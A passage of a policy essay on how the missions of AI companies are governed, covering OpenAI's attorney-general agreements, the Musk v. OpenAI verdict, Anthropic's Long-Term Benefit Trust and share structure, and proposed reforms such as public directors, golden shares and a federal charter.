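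San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes under the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its own rights. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general has that time to study the notice, hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and ask a judge to intervene. The clause does not let him veto the change, and the agreement sets no fine for a breach.

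Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is to receive advance notice of significant changes in how the company is governed.

The directors' divided loyalties may be the biggest weakness. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board, and the agreement required only one more nonprofit-only director within a year. The directors who sit on both boards therefore supervise themselves. As nonprofit directors they have a duty to the mission, but as corporate directors they must balance it against profit, except on safety matters. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the corporation's share price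 rises tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution.

Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. This is a smaller threat for now because the nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote against a director it supported. A more serious gap is that the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice and could argue in court that giving up control betrayed the charity's purpose.

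Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is an exception, but its failure supports Weissman's larger point.

The agreement does well on two parts of the five-part test, because an elected official can enforce it and OpenAI cannot cancel it alone. It does worse on specificity, because the safety duty concerns the directors' reasons. If the committee approved a dangerous model, the attorney general would have to show that its members had been careless or had put profit first, and minutes rarely record a profit motive. Not For Private Gain suggests requiring the committee to write down its reasons when it makes each important decision. That would help, as would a fixed duty, such as an outside test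 before every major release. California's lawsuit of November 2026 relies on other laws, so no court has yet had to interpret the safety terms.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had donated $38 million to help start it as a nonprofit, and he claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. California's attorney general declined to join him. Musk got to trial as a donor who said he had given the money for a particular purpose, and a non-donor could not have brought that claim.

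On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that both of Musk's claims against OpenAI came too late. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

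The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and whether Microsoft had helped it do so. It also has little bearing on a suit by an attorney general, who has ten years under California law to sue over a charitable trust. Musk was poorly placed to represent the public. OpenAI's lawyers called his suit a tactic to slow a rival, and his own AI company had already given up its legal duty to consider the public.

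### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, created a trust to guard their new company's mission. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic says the trust is set up so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors or replace them. Those directors would still have to balance safety against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests on safety matters.

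The public has no say over the trust, and its trustees choose their own successors. Under its 2023 terms, the company and large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, and a big enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Gioino calls this power to change the trust a "kill switch" for investors.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders cast their 50.1% of the vote as a block, and each founder gets one vote on how to cast it. Four of the seven can therefore control the block. Employees have a separate class of stock that votes only on special matters, and their votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity.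 Amazon and Google hold stock with no general vote.

These arrangements protect the trust from Wall Street but leave it open to influence from the people it is supposed to supervise. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president. The president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board's nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The trust will become more independent when enough founders have left for their special share to expire, but that could be decades away. When Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, the trust was in place but had only a right to be consulted.

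Anthropic also faces commercial pressure unrelated to votes. It has $69.8 billion due within 12 months on purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a delay of some months, but its directors would have to consider those bills even if they ignored the share price.

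| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can decide the rest | SpaceX, which Musk controls |
| Who can enforce the mission | Two attorneys general, and holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of $2 million of stock | Nobody |
| Who can weaken the arrangement | OpenAI, with the attorney general's consent for the California agreement | Founders and employees together | No mission duty is left to weaken |

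### Whether mission guardians can hold out

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that such guardians achieve their aims. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), takes its name from the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value in six months, although an unpopular bid for another company also hurt its shares. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

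Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had also defeated their own purpose, since Altman stayed while the board members and many researchers who cared most about safety left. He prefers Anthropic's original design, because trustees who know investors can remove them will not go too far.

A trust that can be ended, however, can impose only limited costs on a company. Suppose that ending Anthropic's trust would cost the company $2 billion in legal trouble, lost staff and bad publicity. If the people with the power to end it cared only about money, they would accept a delay that cost $1 billion but end the trust to avoid one that cost $10 billion. The trust would then fail to restrain the company when caution was most expensive, which may also be when its model was most powerful.

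McDonnell and Rozenshtein cite more encouraging evidence from northern Europe, where foundations control many ordinary businesses, especially in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies perform as well financially as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social effects, but it is also fairly positive. This research covers far more companies than Fried and Reiter's three, and it shows that a company can prosper under a foundation. It is weaker evidence that a foundation would make a company stop selling its main product, because foundations that own ordinary businesses seldom have to consider this.

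After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Hadfield's view looks more accurate now that the trust elects a majority of the board, because those directors could dismiss the chief executive even though the trustees cannot.

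### Whose mission it is

A structure that resisted all this pressure might still not carry out the public's wishes. The founders wrote the missions of both companies, and "benefit of humanity" can justify opposite decisions. Most people in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted companies to show that they can control AI smarter than humans before building it. In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise. A trustee could believe that this plan serves humanity, but nothing requires the trustees to find out what the public thinks or to explain why they disagree.

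That independence is reasonable because trustees can consider foreigners and future generations, who have no vote in American elections, and need not follow every swing in opinion. Politically appointed trustees might not represent "all of humanity" any better. These are good reasons to let trustees reach their own conclusions, but not to let them choose their own successors in private.

### Giving the public a role

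McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority, or send observers. One public director on a board of seven could be outvoted 6–1, but could learn of a dangerous release before it happened. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and must keep its secrets, so the law would have to let a public director warn the regulator.

Volkswagen shows the limits of public directors. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes, appoints two members of the supervisory board and can block major decisions. The state did not prevent Volkswagen from fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which US regulators exposed in 2015. Lower Saxony also wants the company to protect local jobs. A director appointed by an independent safety agency would have less reason to protect the company.

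A veto share, often called a golden share, would give the government more power with less involvement in daily business. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto. A similar share in an AI company could let the government block a change of mission, a weakening of the safety framework, or the release of a model that had failed an outside test. The veto would apply wherever the company operated, and could also cover models used only internally.

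Who holds the share matters as much as its terms. President Trump, who has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, would probably not use a veto the way most poll respondents want, and a future president could use it to reward allies. An independent agency that had to publish its reasons would be a safer holder. Governments also need leverage to get such a share. California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because its nonprofit needed their permission to restructure, but Anthropic has never been a charity and needs no such permission.

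The simplest reform would let the attorney general sue any benefit corporation that ignored its public purpose. Delaware could do this by amending section 367, and no company would have to give up a board seat. The right to sue would achieve little while directors only have to balance interests, so legislators would need to add a requirement that a court could check, such as an independent test before a company releases a frontier model. They would also have to require the attorney general's consent before a company gave up its benefit status, or companies could drop it as easily as xAI did.

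If only benefit corporations faced stricter duties, new AI companies would have a reason to form as ordinary corporations, and existing ones would have a reason to reincorporate in another state. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a federal charter that every AI developer would need, which a regulator could revoke for sufficiently unsafe conduct. This would remove the advantage of choosing a corporate form with looser duties, at least within the United States. Like a law that directly required testing, the charter would need an act of Congress. Its main advantage over such a law is that it could have a public representative present before the company made a decision that the law had not foreseen.
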